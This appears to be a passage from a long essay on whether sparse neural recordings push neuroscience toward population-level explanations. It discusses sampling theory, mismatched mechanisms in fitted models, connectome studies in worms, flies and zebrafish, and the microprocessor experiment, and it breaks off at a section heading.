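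For a smooth manifold, the NTC plays a similar role to the number of points. Gao and Ganguli give the required number of neurons in their 2015 review as K log(NTC)/ε, where K is the number of task variables. The error term there is probably a misprint, because the fuller 2017 paper and the standard theory both have ε². In simulations, Gao and colleagues found that a slightly different formula fits well:

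M = (log₁₀ NTC + 3.5K) / ε²

In 95 per cent of random projections, the error in the distance between any two points on the manifold is at most ε.

If a task has two variables and we can tolerate an error of 20 per cent, an NTC of 100 requires (2 + 7)/0.04, or 225 neurons. If the NTC rises to 10,000, its logarithm only doubles, from 2 to 4, and we need 275. Reducing the error has a much larger effect. With an NTC of 100, we would need 900 neurons to bring the error down to 10 per cent.

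The formula doesn't include the total number of neurons in the brain area. The proofs allow the error to increase slowly with that number, but in Gao and colleagues' simulations it levelled off once the population reached about 10,000 neurons.

### When a few cells matter most

These results assume that activity is randomly oriented relative to the single-neuron axes of state space. In practice, this means many neurons contribute to the difference between any two patterns of activity. Mixed selectivity makes this assumption more likely to hold.

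Suppose we record 50 neurons at random from a population of 1,000. If two patterns of activity differ by the same amount in every neuron, any 50 neurons will give the right distance between them once we scale up for the sample size. If the patterns differ in only one specialised neuron, we have a 95 per cent chance of missing it, and then the two patterns look identical. If we happen to record it, scaling up makes the distance about 4.5 times too large. Even if the patterns differ in ten specialised neurons, our sample will miss all of them about 60 per cent of the time.

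Gao and colleagues also simulated networks with sparse activity, in which only a few neurons contribute strongly to each pattern. The required number of neurons still grew with the logarithm of the NTC, but it was larger and grew faster. To check the assumption in real data, they treated monkey H's 109 recorded neurons as if they were a complete population. Random samples of these neurons distorted the trajectories about as much as random mixtures of all 109 did. This suggests that the recorded neurons were largely interchangeable, but it can't rule out a rare type of cell that the electrodes missed.

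The theory also assumes that the unrecorded neurons are statistically similar to the recorded ones. This could be wrong if responses vary across an area, or if several areas or cell types are involved. Gao and colleagues think the assumption is safest in regions such as the prefrontal and parietal cortex, where neurons with different mixtures of responses lie side by side.

They also suggest why brains might be organised in a way that lets neuroscientists infer population activity from a few neurons. A neuron in the cortex receives input from only about 10,000 others, so it too depends on a small sample of a large population. Evolution may have favoured activity spread widely enough for that sample to reflect the population's state. If so, population-level descriptions work with sparse recordings because of how the brain is organised, and both sides of the dispute are partly right.

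However, development and learning can select a neuron's inputs, so the neuron could rely on a few specialised cells that a randomly placed electrode would almost never find.

### Recovering activity from single trials

Averaging over trials isn't always practical, so Gao and Ganguli also worked out what researchers can learn without it. Suppose the true activity lies in a flat region of state space with K dimensions (K no longer means the number of task variables). Researchers record M neurons while the animal passes through P different states. They can recover the dimensionality and decode the animal's behaviour if M and P are both greater than K and, roughly:

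SNR × √(MP) > K

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio of a single neuron. If K is 20 and the SNR is 0.1, MP (the number of neurons times the number of states) must exceed 40,000. Neurons and states can partly substitute for each other, so researchers would need slightly more than either 200 neurons and 200 states or 400 neurons and 100 states.

Gao and Ganguli tested the theory on a simulated network of 5,000 neurons with a K of 20 and an SNR of 5. The results changed sharply from inaccurate to accurate where the theory predicted. The rough condition is too lenient for small samples. For this network, their full formula requires about 75 states and 75 neurons, which is still only 1.5 per cent of the neurons.

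The measurement-limits argument is therefore weaker for the geometry of activity than the tiny samples suggest. By the formula for averaged data, about 100 neurons would be enough to recover the path of a single reach to within 20 per cent, even in an area with millions of neurons. This estimate assumes that neurons are well mixed and that no small group dominates. These are assumptions about the brain, and a sparse recording can't fully check them.

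### The right activity from the wrong mechanism

The mechanism that produces neural activity is harder to recover than the shape of that activity. Researchers often fit an artificial network to recorded activity and study the fitted network to learn how the brain works. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on simulated networks with known mechanisms.

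Two kinds of network can add up a signal over time and remember the total. In a line attractor, one pattern of activity excites itself just strongly enough to cancel its own decay. Each total therefore corresponds to a stable state, and these states form a line in state space. In a feedforward chain, each pattern passes its activity on to the next instead of sustaining itself, and the memory lasts until the activity reaches the end of the chain.

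If a neuron's activity fades with a time constant τ, a pattern of activity that excites itself with strength λ fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − λ). If τ is 10 milliseconds and λ is 0.99, a memory held in that pattern lasts about a second. A chain of 100 steps with no self-excitation could hold a memory for about as long.

Qian and colleagues took 5 per cent of the neurons from each network and fitted their activity with a standard model that had five hidden dimensions. Both fitted models reproduced the recorded activity very well, and in both, one pattern took more than 64 times as long to fade as any other. Earlier researchers had treated a ratio above 2 as a sign of an approximate line attractor. By that standard both networks were line attractors, which was correct for one but wrong for the chain.

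The model could not represent a long chain with only five dimensions, because the activity would soon reach the end. It could hold the memory long enough only through self-excitation.

Qian and colleagues also analyzed mathematically a chain driven by random noise, where researchers record only the neurons at its far end. The fitted model gets the connections among the recorded neurons right. But one of those neurons receives its input from the unrecorded part of the chain, and the model wrongly attributes this input to the neuron exciting itself. As the unrecorded part grows longer, the strength of this false self-excitation approaches 1, the value a line attractor requires.

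Models fitted to other networks had planes of stable states, isolated stable states and repeating cycles that the networks themselves did not have. Four fitting methods produced models whose structure did not match the network's when they used data from only 5 or 10 per cent of the neurons. Adding hidden units to stand in for the missing neurons did not solve the problem.

When the simulated network was a line attractor, the fitted model recovered it even from 5 per cent of the neurons. Failing to find a line attractor would therefore be evidence against one, but finding one is only weak evidence for it, because a chain can give the same result. Researchers have used models of this kind to argue for line attractors in real brains, including one in the hypothalamus that seems to encode an aggressive state. Those line attractors may exist, but a good model fit isn't enough to show that they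 do.

A preference for simple models makes this worse. Researchers usually choose the smallest number of hidden dimensions that captures a fixed share of the variation. Qian and colleagues say that by this rule they would have chosen at most two dimensions for their networks, which would have ruled out a long chain before fitting began.

These errors matter to the wider dispute because an attractor is itself a population-level explanation. In these simulations, sparse recordings left out the circuit and also gave a wrong account of the population, biased towards the kind of stable states that Hopfield made famous. Measurement limits can therefore favour a particular population-level explanation whether or not it is true.

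### What would reveal the mechanism

Recording more neurons would help, but the number required may be very large. Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent computing by biological neural networks* that a few thousand neurons may be enough to read a population's state at one moment, but that predicting how that state will change over several seconds may take millions.

Part of their evidence concerns how many neurons a network needs, rather than how many a researcher must record. In their simulations, a network of about a million neurons that responded within about a millisecond could sustain a process lasting seconds, but a network of only a thousand such neurons could not.

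To study the effect of recording only some neurons, they analysed a much simpler model with one hidden variable that settles into one of two states. The error in the variable's estimated growth rate was proportional to its timescale divided by the square root of the number of recorded neurons. A process ten times slower would therefore need a hundred times as many neurons for the same accuracy. If 1,000 neurons were enough for a process lasting a tenth of a second, one lasting a second would need 100,000. A real cortex may not follow this rule, but the model shows that a sample large enough to recover a shape may be far too small to recover the dynamics.

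Dinc and colleagues also show that a computation with a few hidden variables can produce high-dimensional activity, because each neuron can respond to those variables in its own nonlinear way. In the three-neuron example, neuron C's nonlinear response bent the ring out of its plane. We therefore can't use the dimensionality of neural activity alone to establish or refute the strong principle.

An accurate reading of a hidden state can also come with a wrong account of how that state changes. Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, showed this in a single simulated neuron. They trained models on the neuron's current and voltage, without information about the gates that control the flow of ions through its membrane. In one test, they could recover more than 99 per cent of the variation in the fastest gate's state from the models. But the rates of change that the models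 implied for this gate did not match the true equations.

Experimenters can sometimes tell rival mechanisms apart by disturbing the system. If they push the activity of a line attractor to a new point on the line, it should stay there. If they add activity halfway along a chain, that activity should travel to the end and disappear.

Some fitted models do predict the effects of disturbances. *CORNN* (2023) reports that a model fitted to a sample of units from a simulated network reproduced their response to a disturbance that was not in the fitting data, although the paper warns against treating the model's connections as real synapses. But when Qian and colleagues applied the same fitting method to 5 per cent of a different network, it produced a false cycle. They also leave open how precisely an experimenter would have to target a disturbance to tell a line attractor from a chain in a real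 brain.

Wiring data can also help, even without the strengths of the connections. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes models fitted to the activity of a simulated zebrafish. A model without wiring data largely missed the influence of one group of neurons on another. It relied on false connections within the second group, which let it use memory in place of sensory input. A second model, given a yes-or-no list of the possible connections between the groups, recovered the pattern of excitation and inhibition and the relative strengths of the connections.

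The measurement-limits argument is much stronger for mechanisms than for geometry. Several mechanisms can fit a small sample of activity equally well, and common methods tend to select the one with the fewest parts. The zebrafish simulation suggests that a connectome could correct some of the resulting errors.

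## Animals whose neurons or wiring are almost completely measured

Neuroscientists have not yet measured all the activity, all the wiring and the strength of every connection in any one animal, but they have come close to making some of these measurements separately. They have recorded far more neurons in mice than before, imaged much of the brain at once in worms and young fish, and mapped the wiring in worms and flies. If limited data led neuroscience to population-level explanations, researchers should rely less on such explanations where the relevant data are no longer limited.

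### Ten thousand neurons, then a million

The number of recorded neurons affects how complex a population appears. In *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016) found that dimensionality in the sensory cortex of rats increased linearly with the number of neurons they analysed. Low dimensionality in a small sample could therefore be due to the sample's size.

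In 2019 Carsen Stringer and colleagues analysed a much larger recording, described earlier, of about 10,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex responding to 2,800 natural images. They found that the variance along the nth principal component was roughly proportional to 1/n. Under this rule, the later components are individually small but together hold much of the variance. With 10,000 components, the first 100 would hold just over half the variance, and the first 1,400 or so would hold 80 per cent. If the variance fell as 1/n² instead, the first three would hold 80 per cent.

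Stringer and colleagues argued that with a much slower decline, a tiny change in an image could greatly change the visual cortex's response. On their account, the cortex uses about as many dimensions as it can while still responding similarly to similar images.

Later analyses of mouse visual cortex disagree about how high-dimensional the neural responses are. Principal component analysis can overestimate the dimensionality of a curved manifold. Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, therefore reanalysed Stringer's data with a method that estimates intrinsic dimension from the distances between points. The responses to the 2,800 images still lay on a high-dimensional manifold, which supports Stringer and colleagues' conclusion.

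*Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) disputes the 1/n rule. With better corrections for noise, the later components shrink faster than Stringer and colleagues thought, so the code is substantially lower-dimensional. Models of the visual cortex also predicted the main population patterns over 25 per cent better than they predicted single neurons. This is a good reason to describe the population, but part of the advantage may come from pooling, which reduces noise whether or not the brain uses the pooled signal.

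Manley and colleagues raised the number of neurons imaged to a million, recording across the cortex of mice that were running, grooming or resting. Their method divides the neurons into two groups, finds patterns of activity that rise and fall together in both, and tests those patterns on time points not used to find them. This filters out noise confined to single neurons. The number of reliable dimensions kept growing as they added neurons, without leveling off.

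In recordings from Alipasha Vaziri's laboratory, sixteen dimensions related to behaviour accounted for half the variance in neural activity. The rest was spread over thousands of dimensions, and Rockefeller University reports that more than 90 per cent of the dimensions had no connection to the animals' spontaneous movements or sensory input. Vaziri says earlier estimates of dimensionality may have been wrong because researchers could not record enough neurons. The laboratory does not know what the extra dimensions do, though Vaziri suggests that some may reflect internal states such as hunger or motivation.

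Small samples therefore hid much of the activity, but Manley and colleagues still described what they found as dimensions of a population. Their microscope removed much of the limit on how many neurons they could record, but it didn't provide wiring data, so we can't tell from their choice what they would have done with a connectome.

### A ceiling on one measure and not on another

Wang, Mai and colleagues (2025) did find a ceiling. In *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, they imaged the brains of larval zebrafish ten times a second while the fish hunted or behaved spontaneously. They analysed about 2,000 spots per fish, each of which probably combined several neighbouring neurons. As they included more spots, the participation ratio rose and then levelled off.

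The different measures explain much of this disagreement. Suppose that all neurons vary by the same amount, and let r be the typical size of the correlation between two of them (strictly, the square root of the average squared correlation). The participation ratio for N neurons is then:

D = N / (1 + (N − 1)r²)

If r is only 0.05, the ratio grows as follows:

| Neurons | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
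| 100 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 286 |
| 10,000 | 385 |
| 1,000,000 | 400 |

D is close to N when there are few neurons, which is why early recordings showed steady growth, but it approaches 1/r² as more neurons are added. The participation ratio gives most weight to the largest components, so it is barely changed by the thousands of small but reliable ones that Manley and colleagues counted. Wang and colleagues add that growth can also look unlimited when researchers expand their recording outwards from one region, because each new region brings neurons that behave differently from those in the last.

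Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, predicted that dimensionality in the mouse visual cortex would level off by a few thousand neurons. They applied a fuller version of the formula, which allows neurons to vary by different amounts, to 26 electrode recordings of 125 to 520 neurons. They checked the method on imaging data from the frontal cortex, where estimates based on 275 neurons agreed well with direct measurements from up to 10,000.

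They also proposed that the ceiling results from strong connections among neurons in the same network. In their models, these connections create many weak correlations, which limit the dimensionality. They tested more than 32,000 pairs of neurons and found that connection patterns that affect dimensionality in the models are common in mouse and human brains. This explains a property of the population by the statistics of its wiring, without specifying what any particular neuron does, so it does not fit neatly on either side of the dispute.

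High dimensionality might also come from small circuits that each do something different. *The spatial and temporal structure of neural activity across the fly brain* reports evidence for this from imaging every cell in a large part of the brains of adult fruit flies. The activity of most neurons followed running and flailing. The remaining activity was high-dimensional and came from small clusters of neighbouring neurons that may correspond to genetically defined cell types. A circuit-level explanation of the fly brain may therefore need the dimensions that a summary usually discards. In mice, by contrast, the extra dimensions spread across the cortex and did not form distinct clusters in any one region.

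These results undermine the claim that the brain always compresses its activity into a handful of dimensions. They don't refute population-level explanation, which doesn't require activity to have few dimensions. Perich points out that even if researchers needed 900 principal components to describe 1,000 neurons, a simpler structure could still exist within that 900-dimensional space.

### A manifold in a worm with a wiring diagram

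*C. elegans* is a better test because its nervous system is small and researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986. In 2015 Saul Kato and colleagues imaged more than 100 neurons at once, a large share of the brain, in the heads of immobilised worms. They could identify many of the cells by name, and could have organised their account around the connections between them.

The team used principal component analysis and found that neural activity moved repeatedly around a loop in a low-dimensional space. Different stretches of the loop corresponded to commands for crawling forwards, reversing and turning. The worms could not carry out these commands, so the team identified them from neurons whose role in moving worms was already known. Urai and colleagues cite the work as an example of low-dimensional activity during "fictive" locomotion, in which the nervous system produces the signals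 for crawling while the body stays still.

Slow drift is unlikely to explain the loop, since the activity kept returning to the same stretches. A small sample can't explain why Kato and colleagues chose this description. They wanted to know how a brain assembles single movements into longer sequences, and they found that neurons across the brain took part together. A list of connections would not have shown that pattern as clearly.

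Still, the wiring diagram available to Kato and colleagues had the usual gaps in the strengths and signs of connections. Someone who favours the measurement-limits argument can say that the missing strengths and signs were the most important part of the circuit.

### Stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured how signals travel between neurons, which the wiring map does not show. They genetically modified worms so that a focused laser could activate a single neuron while a microscope recorded the calcium signals of the others. Every 30 seconds, they stimulated another neuron for about a third or half of a second.

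Researchers combined recordings from 113 worms to test 23,433 pairs of neurons, two thirds of all possible pairs in the head, covering 186 of its 188 neurons. Only 1,310 pairs, about 6 per cent, met their strict standard for a functional connection. Of these, 11 per cent were inhibitory, though the true share is probably higher because inhibition can be detected only in a neuron that is already active.

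A functional connection in this atlas means that stimulating one neuron reliably changes another's activity by any route. The shortest wired path between two such neurons averaged 2.1 steps, so Randi and colleagues simulated the entire network to compare the atlas fairly with the anatomy. They took each connection's strength from the number of synapses and its sign from gene expression, then activated one simulated neuron at a time.

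Pairs with a strong predicted response tended to have a stronger measured one. But across all pairs the predictions were poor. Their R² was below zero, which means that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the strengths and signs of the mapped connections to fit their measurements, without adding new connections, agreement improved but remained poor.

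This is partly because neurons can also communicate without synapses, by releasing neuropeptides, chemical signals that drift through the surrounding fluid to other cells. The neuron RID has few and weak outgoing connections, yet many neurons responded when the researchers stimulated it. Three kinds of neuron responded strongly, though based on the wiring they should not have responded. Their responses shrank or disappeared in mutant worms that could not release neuropeptides normally. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that appeared to communicate only in this way, some in less than a second.

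The atlas was also better than the wiring at predicting which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms. Its predictions were best when the simulation drove six particular neurons instead of all of them. The researchers chose those six because they gave the best fit, so the number six means little. But the result suggests that some neurons matter much more than others, which a description of the population's trajectory would not reveal.

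These results mean that the worm's connectome removes only part of the measurement limit on circuit-level explanation. Anyone who set out in 2015 to explain the worm's activity from its wiring would have had a poor guide to how signals travel.

The atlas has its own limits. The modified worms moved much more slowly than ordinary ones even when free to move, and during recording they could barely move. Neuropeptides may also spread more effectively through a tiny worm than through a mammal's brain. Stimulating neurons one at a time also can't show what a group does together.

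Ribeiro, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026), in *Critical scaling of cortical ensembles without cooperative amplification*, used light to activate between 1 and 16 neurons in the mouse visual cortex while imaging hundreds of their neighbours. The neighbours' response grew as the number of spikes raised to the power of about 0.285, so ten times as many spikes produced slightly less than twice the response. It didn't jump once a group was large enough, as it should have if neurons need to act together to have much influence. But as the groups grew, the researchers could tell more clearly from the surrounding activity which group they had stimulated. These results support the argument that groups carry more specific information, but weaken the argument that neurons must act together to have much influence. Sixteen neurons is a small group for the cortex, however, and larger groups might behave differently.

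### The fly's compass

The fruit fly is the clearest case of wiring explaining a population-level object. In the 1990s, theorists trying to explain head-direction cells in rats proposed that these cells act as a ring. Each cell excites those that prefer similar headings, and inhibition keeps the rest quiet. This produces a single "bump" of activity, which can stay anywhere on the ring and so can store any heading. To track a turn, something must move the bump around the ring.

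In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman saw such a bump in flies walking on a ball under a microscope. The cells form a physical ring near the centre of the brain. The bump moved around the ring as the fly turned, and it persisted in the dark, though it drifted from the true heading.

As with cells A, B and C, the activity alone was consistent with several mechanisms. Further experiments and the connectome narrowed these down in the fly. One set of cells receives the bump's position from the ring and sends it back shifted one step clockwise, while another sends it back shifted one step anticlockwise. When the fly turns, one set becomes more active than the other, which moves the bump in that set's direction. Other cells provide the inhibition that keeps the activity to a single bump.

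A fly doesn't always travel in the direction it faces, because wind can push it sideways. Urai and colleagues describe how researchers also used the connectome to work out a way for the fly to calculate its direction of travel relative to the outside world, which no one had found from activity alone. The important clue was a precise offset in the connections between two cell types, PFN and hΔB.

A simplified version shows why an offset is useful. One group of cells carries a bump shifted 45 degrees to the left of the fly's heading and becomes more active the faster the fly moves in that direction. Another group does the same for 45 degrees to the right. If each bump is shaped like a cosine, adding them works like adding two arrows. The sum peaks in the direction the fly is moving, which is straight ahead when the bumps are equally strong and about 18 degrees to the left when the left bump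 is twice as strong. The offset in the wiring produces the 45-degree shift, and the receiving cells add the bumps.

This is a circuit-level explanation because it depends on which cell types connect and how far their connections are displaced. It can also predict the effect of silencing one cell type or moving its connections. Garner, Kind and colleagues have since used the same kind of data to predict which visual features flies use to navigate (*Connectomic reconstruction predicts visual features used for navigation*, 2024).

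But the theorists had described the population idea, a ring of states, before anyone saw such a ring in a fly, so later researchers knew what a suitable circuit would have to do. Without that idea, the offset between two cell types would have looked like any other detail in a very large wiring map. The wiring explains how the brain produces the ring, but researchers still need the ring to explain why that wiring is useful.

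The fly may be unusually easy to explain in this way. Its head-direction cells are arranged in the brain according to the headings they represent, and researchers can identify the same cell types in every fly. Head-direction cells in mammals have no such visible arrangement, so it might be harder to find a mouse's compass from its connectome.

### Predicting activity from wiring

Researchers had recorded the bump of activity in the fly's compass before they traced the compass's wiring. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues tried to predict activity from the wiring without using any recordings. They modeled the motion-detecting parts of the fly's visual system as a network of 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections.

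The connectome supplied the number of synapses between neurons, and gene expression helped determine which connections excite and which inhibit. The team assumed that neurons of the same type share the same properties, and that connections between the same two types have the same strength per synapse. These assumptions left 734 unknown numbers instead of more than a million. The team set those numbers by training 50 copies of the network to detect motion in video clips, then compared the ten best copies with results from 26 experimental studies.

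Together, the ten networks correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark. They also identified the two families of neurons, T4 and T5, known to respond to particular directions of motion. When the researchers kept the wiring but chose the unknown numbers at random, the networks still predicted the light and dark preferences correctly but predicted direction poorly. Predictions were also poor when the researchers trained the networks but specified only which cell types connect, without the detailed wiring between individual neurons.

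The approach therefore required a third kind of information, a good guess about what the circuit is for. Motion detection was a safe choice because scientists had studied it in flies for decades. Nobody could guess the purpose of most of a mouse's cortex as confidently.

Even with the right wiring and task, the networks did not all predict the same neural responses. In some of the 50 networks, a type of T4 neuron that responds to upward motion in real flies responded to downward motion, and in others it had no preference. The networks with the correct preference had the lowest average error at the task, but only by about 0.4 per cent compared with those with the opposite preference. These two groups also differed in whether two of the cell types that provide input to T4 responded to light or dark. Recording from one T4 neuron would show which group was right, and therefore how both input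 cell types respond.

Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar developed a general theory of this problem in 2025. They trained a simulated "student" network that had the same connections as a "teacher" network, but unknown properties for its individual neurons. The student could often learn the teacher's task while its neurons behaved quite differently. Recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons could be enough to correct the student's remaining neurons. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* summarises the theoretical result as one wiring diagram that allows many patterns of activity until a few recordings rule most of them out.

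For example, the self-exciting pattern of activity described earlier lasts about a second at a strength of 0.99, but would last only a tenth of a second at 0.9. A connectome would show the same connection in both cases, but one recording of how quickly the activity fades would be enough to distinguish them.

How well wiring predicts neural activity also depends on how dense the connections are. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this with simulated networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. When only 10 per cent of possible connections existed, models built from data on which neurons were connected, but not how strongly, predicted activity with a typical correlation of 0.85. At 80 per cent, the correlation fell to 0.38. When the models also included rough estimates of connection strength, the correlation stayed above 0.9 at every density. Real brains are sparsely connected, so connectomes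 may be more informative than a worst-case theory implies.

The reverse problem is whether complete activity can reveal the wiring. Researchers can test this on the simulated zebrafish described earlier because its designers know its circuit exactly. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* reports models fitted to noise-free recordings, taken every millisecond, of all 36 units whose activity they had to predict. An automated search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the code, found a model almost ten times as accurate as the best standard forecasting methods.

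That model failed when the fish saw a kind of motion that had not been in the training data, because it relied on regularities specific to the familiar stimuli. A second model, which was also given the list of possible connections, predicted responses to the new motion much better, and its error in estimating how the units affect each other was less than a thirtieth of the first model's. The data had no missing units and no noise, so subsampling can't explain the first model's mistakes. Complete activity data from only 36 units were not enough to recover the mechanism, and the first model predicted responses to familiar stimuli well even though its mechanism was wrong.

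### Which predictions held

If the measurement-limits argument is right, researchers should have returned to circuit-level explanation once they had the data for it. They did so for the fly's compass and motion detectors, but not in Kato and colleagues' study of the worm. Supporters of the argument can reply that the worm's connectome omitted too much, and Randi and colleagues' results make this reply credible. But the reply also makes the argument harder to test, because if lifting the limit requires a connectome that includes connection strengths, signs and neuropeptides, no animal has yet met the condition.

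The fly's success is also ambiguous evidence for the argument. Fly researchers have genetic tools for switching particular cell types on and off, and the same types recur from one animal to the next. They might have preferred circuit-level explanations even without a connectome, and many did before there was one.

On the Hopfieldian view, population descriptions should remain useful when the data improve, and in the worm and the fly they did. The worm's loop came from one of the most complete recordings available at the time, and the fly's ring is still part of the explanation after researchers traced the cells behind it. Hopfieldians also make a stronger claim, that population spaces explain cognition at the first level and wiring only at the second. The fly is evidence against this claim as a general rule, because researchers needed particular connections to explain how it computes its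 direction of travel. Hopfieldians could answer that tracking a heading is too simple to count as cognition in their sense, but then they could no longer use the ring as evidence for the claim.

Researchers described a nervous system of 302 neurons as a loop in state space, but explained motion detection in a fly visual network of 45,669 neurons by its cell types. If people choose descriptions they can understand, we would expect the opposite, with individual cells used more often to describe small systems and populations to describe large ones. Size may matter less than repetition, since the fly's visual system repeats the same small circuit hundreds of times and a person can understand the network by learning 64 cell types and how they connect.

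The related idea that the question determines the level of explanation fits these cases better. Kato and colleagues found a loop when they asked how a whole brain organises a sequence of actions. The fly researchers wanted to know how cells perform a particular calculation, and they found a circuit. But it is easy to match questions to answers once both are known, and nobody wrote this prediction down beforehand.

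A fairer test may soon be possible in the larval zebrafish. Scientists have already recorded activity across the whole brain of one fish, and *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* says that a map of every synapse in the same fish is due for release. Researchers will then have both kinds of data for a single vertebrate brain, which has far more neurons than a worm's and lacks the regular repetition of a fly's eye.

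## The microprocessor experiment and its replies

Neuroscientists have not measured any animal's nervous system completely, so a supporter of the measurement-limits argument can always say that the unmeasured part was the important one. That objection does not apply to a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used standard neuroscience methods to analyze a simulated computer chip, because they could read the state of every transistor at every moment. Engineers already knew how the chip worked, so Jonas and Kording had a ground truth, meaning independent knowledge against which to check their analysis.

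### A radio and a robot

The idea came from a humorous essay about biology, *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002), which imagined biologists trying to find out how a radio works. They would take a hundred radios, cut a transistor out of each, and report that the loss causes a statistically significant buzz. After many such experiments they might draw boxes and arrows linking the antenna, the circuit board and the speaker, but nobody could build a radio from that drawing, as they could from the circuit diagram an engineer would draw by tracing the parts.

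*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells the story with a computer as the object of study. One group measures the heat from each part and finds that the processor is a "hub", active in almost every task. A physiologist finds a point in the processor that responds weakly to certain numbers and concludes that the region represents numbers. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and shows that those with faulty displays share damage to the video card. The heat measurements help to diagnose broken disk controllers, but nobody in the story learns how a computer computes. Brown argues that neuroscience needs a shared theory of mechanisms.

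*On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering* (Marom, Meir and colleagues, 2009) reports a real experiment, whereas in a story the author decides what the characters find. The researchers connected a Lego robot's two ultrasonic sensors to a dish of living cortical neurons, so that obstacles on the left and right triggered stimulation at different places in the dish. A program steered the robot using only the order in which eight particular neurons fired their first spikes in response. The robot avoided obstacles for 25 minutes.

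The researchers then played the part of a physiologist who had never seen the program and suspected that the population's overall firing rate carried the message. They counted the spikes of about 60 neurons in 5-millisecond steps, regardless of which neuron fired, and trained a classifier on the counts to tell left from right. It was about 90 per cent accurate on data not used in training. The program did not use the rate and depended instead on which particular neurons fired, but many physiologists would have concluded from this result that the population's rate was the code.

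Each stimulus changed both the order of the first spikes and the overall rate, so either could be used to identify the side. The robot was like the hypothetical animal described earlier, in which the activity of three neurons traced a circle that nothing in the animal used. In both cases a population-level description predicts well but is wrong about the mechanism, and recording more neurons would not expose the mistake.

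A different experiment could tell the two theories apart. If someone changed the order of the eight neurons' spikes but kept the overall rate the same, the robot would turn the wrong way. Ehud Ahissar, who reviewed the paper, proposed that a suitable experiment could rule out the weaker of two such theories. Marom and colleagues agreed that this might work for their robot, which had a single known design, but doubted that it would always work in biology, where one model might fit better under some conditions and another under others.

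### What it means to understand a chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran the Apple I and whose close relatives ran the Commodore 64 and the Atari games console. A team called Visual6502 had already dissolved the casings of several chips, photographed the silicon and traced the connections among 3,510 transistors, much as connectomics teams trace neurons. The resulting simulation is accurate enough to run commercial games, and it gives the voltage on every wire without noise.

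A transistor in this chip is a switch with three terminals, and the voltage at one of them controls whether current can flow between the other two. Jonas and Kording treated each change from off to on as a spike. They used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as behaviours. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play them and had no joystick, so the chip only started each game and drew its opening frames.

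Computer science students learn what a good explanation of a processor looks like. The processor repeats a cycle in which it reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. If the instruction is to add two numbers, the decoder sends signals that connect the registers, which store one byte each, to the arithmetic logic unit. This unit contains adders made of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors.

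We can follow this down to the gates. In binary, 0 + 0 is 00, 0 + 1 and 1 + 0 are both 01, and 1 + 1 is 10. The right-hand digit follows the exclusive-or rule from the tone-and-light example. The left-hand digit, the carry, is 1 only when both inputs are 1. A NAND gate gives 0 if both inputs are 1, and gives 1 otherwise. Four NAND gates can produce the right-hand digit, and a fifth can produce the carry by reversing the first gate's output.

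Someone who knows this design can predict the effect of a fault without simulating anything. If the first gate sticks at 1, the adder will give 1 for 1 + 1 but still get the other three sums right. So the explanation passes Feynman's test. It is also a circuit-level explanation, because it names particular parts and the connections between them. But Jonas and Kording point out that most of it concerns modules such as registers and leaves out what individual transistors do.

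*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) is partly a response to their study. It defines the goal as a "faithful summary" that represents a computation accurately and concisely. A complete record of the transistors is accurate but not concise. The methods of neuroscience had to turn that record into something like the account of registers and adders.

### One transistor at a time

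Jonas and Kording first used an algorithm to sort the transistors around three of the registers into types by their connections, as researchers have done with neurons. One type stored information between ticks of the chip's clock. Two others mostly reversed signals, and another controlled when the registers exchanged data with a shared set of wires.

They call this result superficially impressive and object that the chip has only one physical type of transistor. That seems harsh, because identical parts can do different jobs, and the algorithm grouped parts with similar jobs from their wiring alone. But someone still had to recognise what those jobs were, and the groups did not show how the chip carries out an instruction.

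Next they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game failed | 1,565 |
| One game failed | 186 |
| Two games failed | 200 |
| All three games failed | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

The chip's transistors carry out simple operations that any program can use, so none of the 186 is a "Donkey Kong transistor", although a neuroscientist might conclude that some are. Suppose one of them helps with subtraction and, among the games tested, only Donkey Kong subtracts anything before its first frame. The transistor will look specific to Donkey Kong until someone tests another game that subtracts that early.

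"Disabled" is also a loose term for what the simulation did to the transistors. It locked each one "on", which is more like making a neuron fire constantly than killing it. Locking them "off" might have produced different counts.

The third method was the tuning curve, which plots a neuron's firing rate against some property of the world. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the pixel the chip had just drawn in Space Invaders. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, some with a single peak like that of a cell in visual cortex. They show five of these and say that none is directly involved in setting brightness. The tuning probably arises because the game passes through stages. If one stage has a bright screen and also makes a certain transistor switch on more often, that transistor's activity will rise with brightness even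 though it has nothing to do with the picture.

### From pairs of transistors to the whole chip

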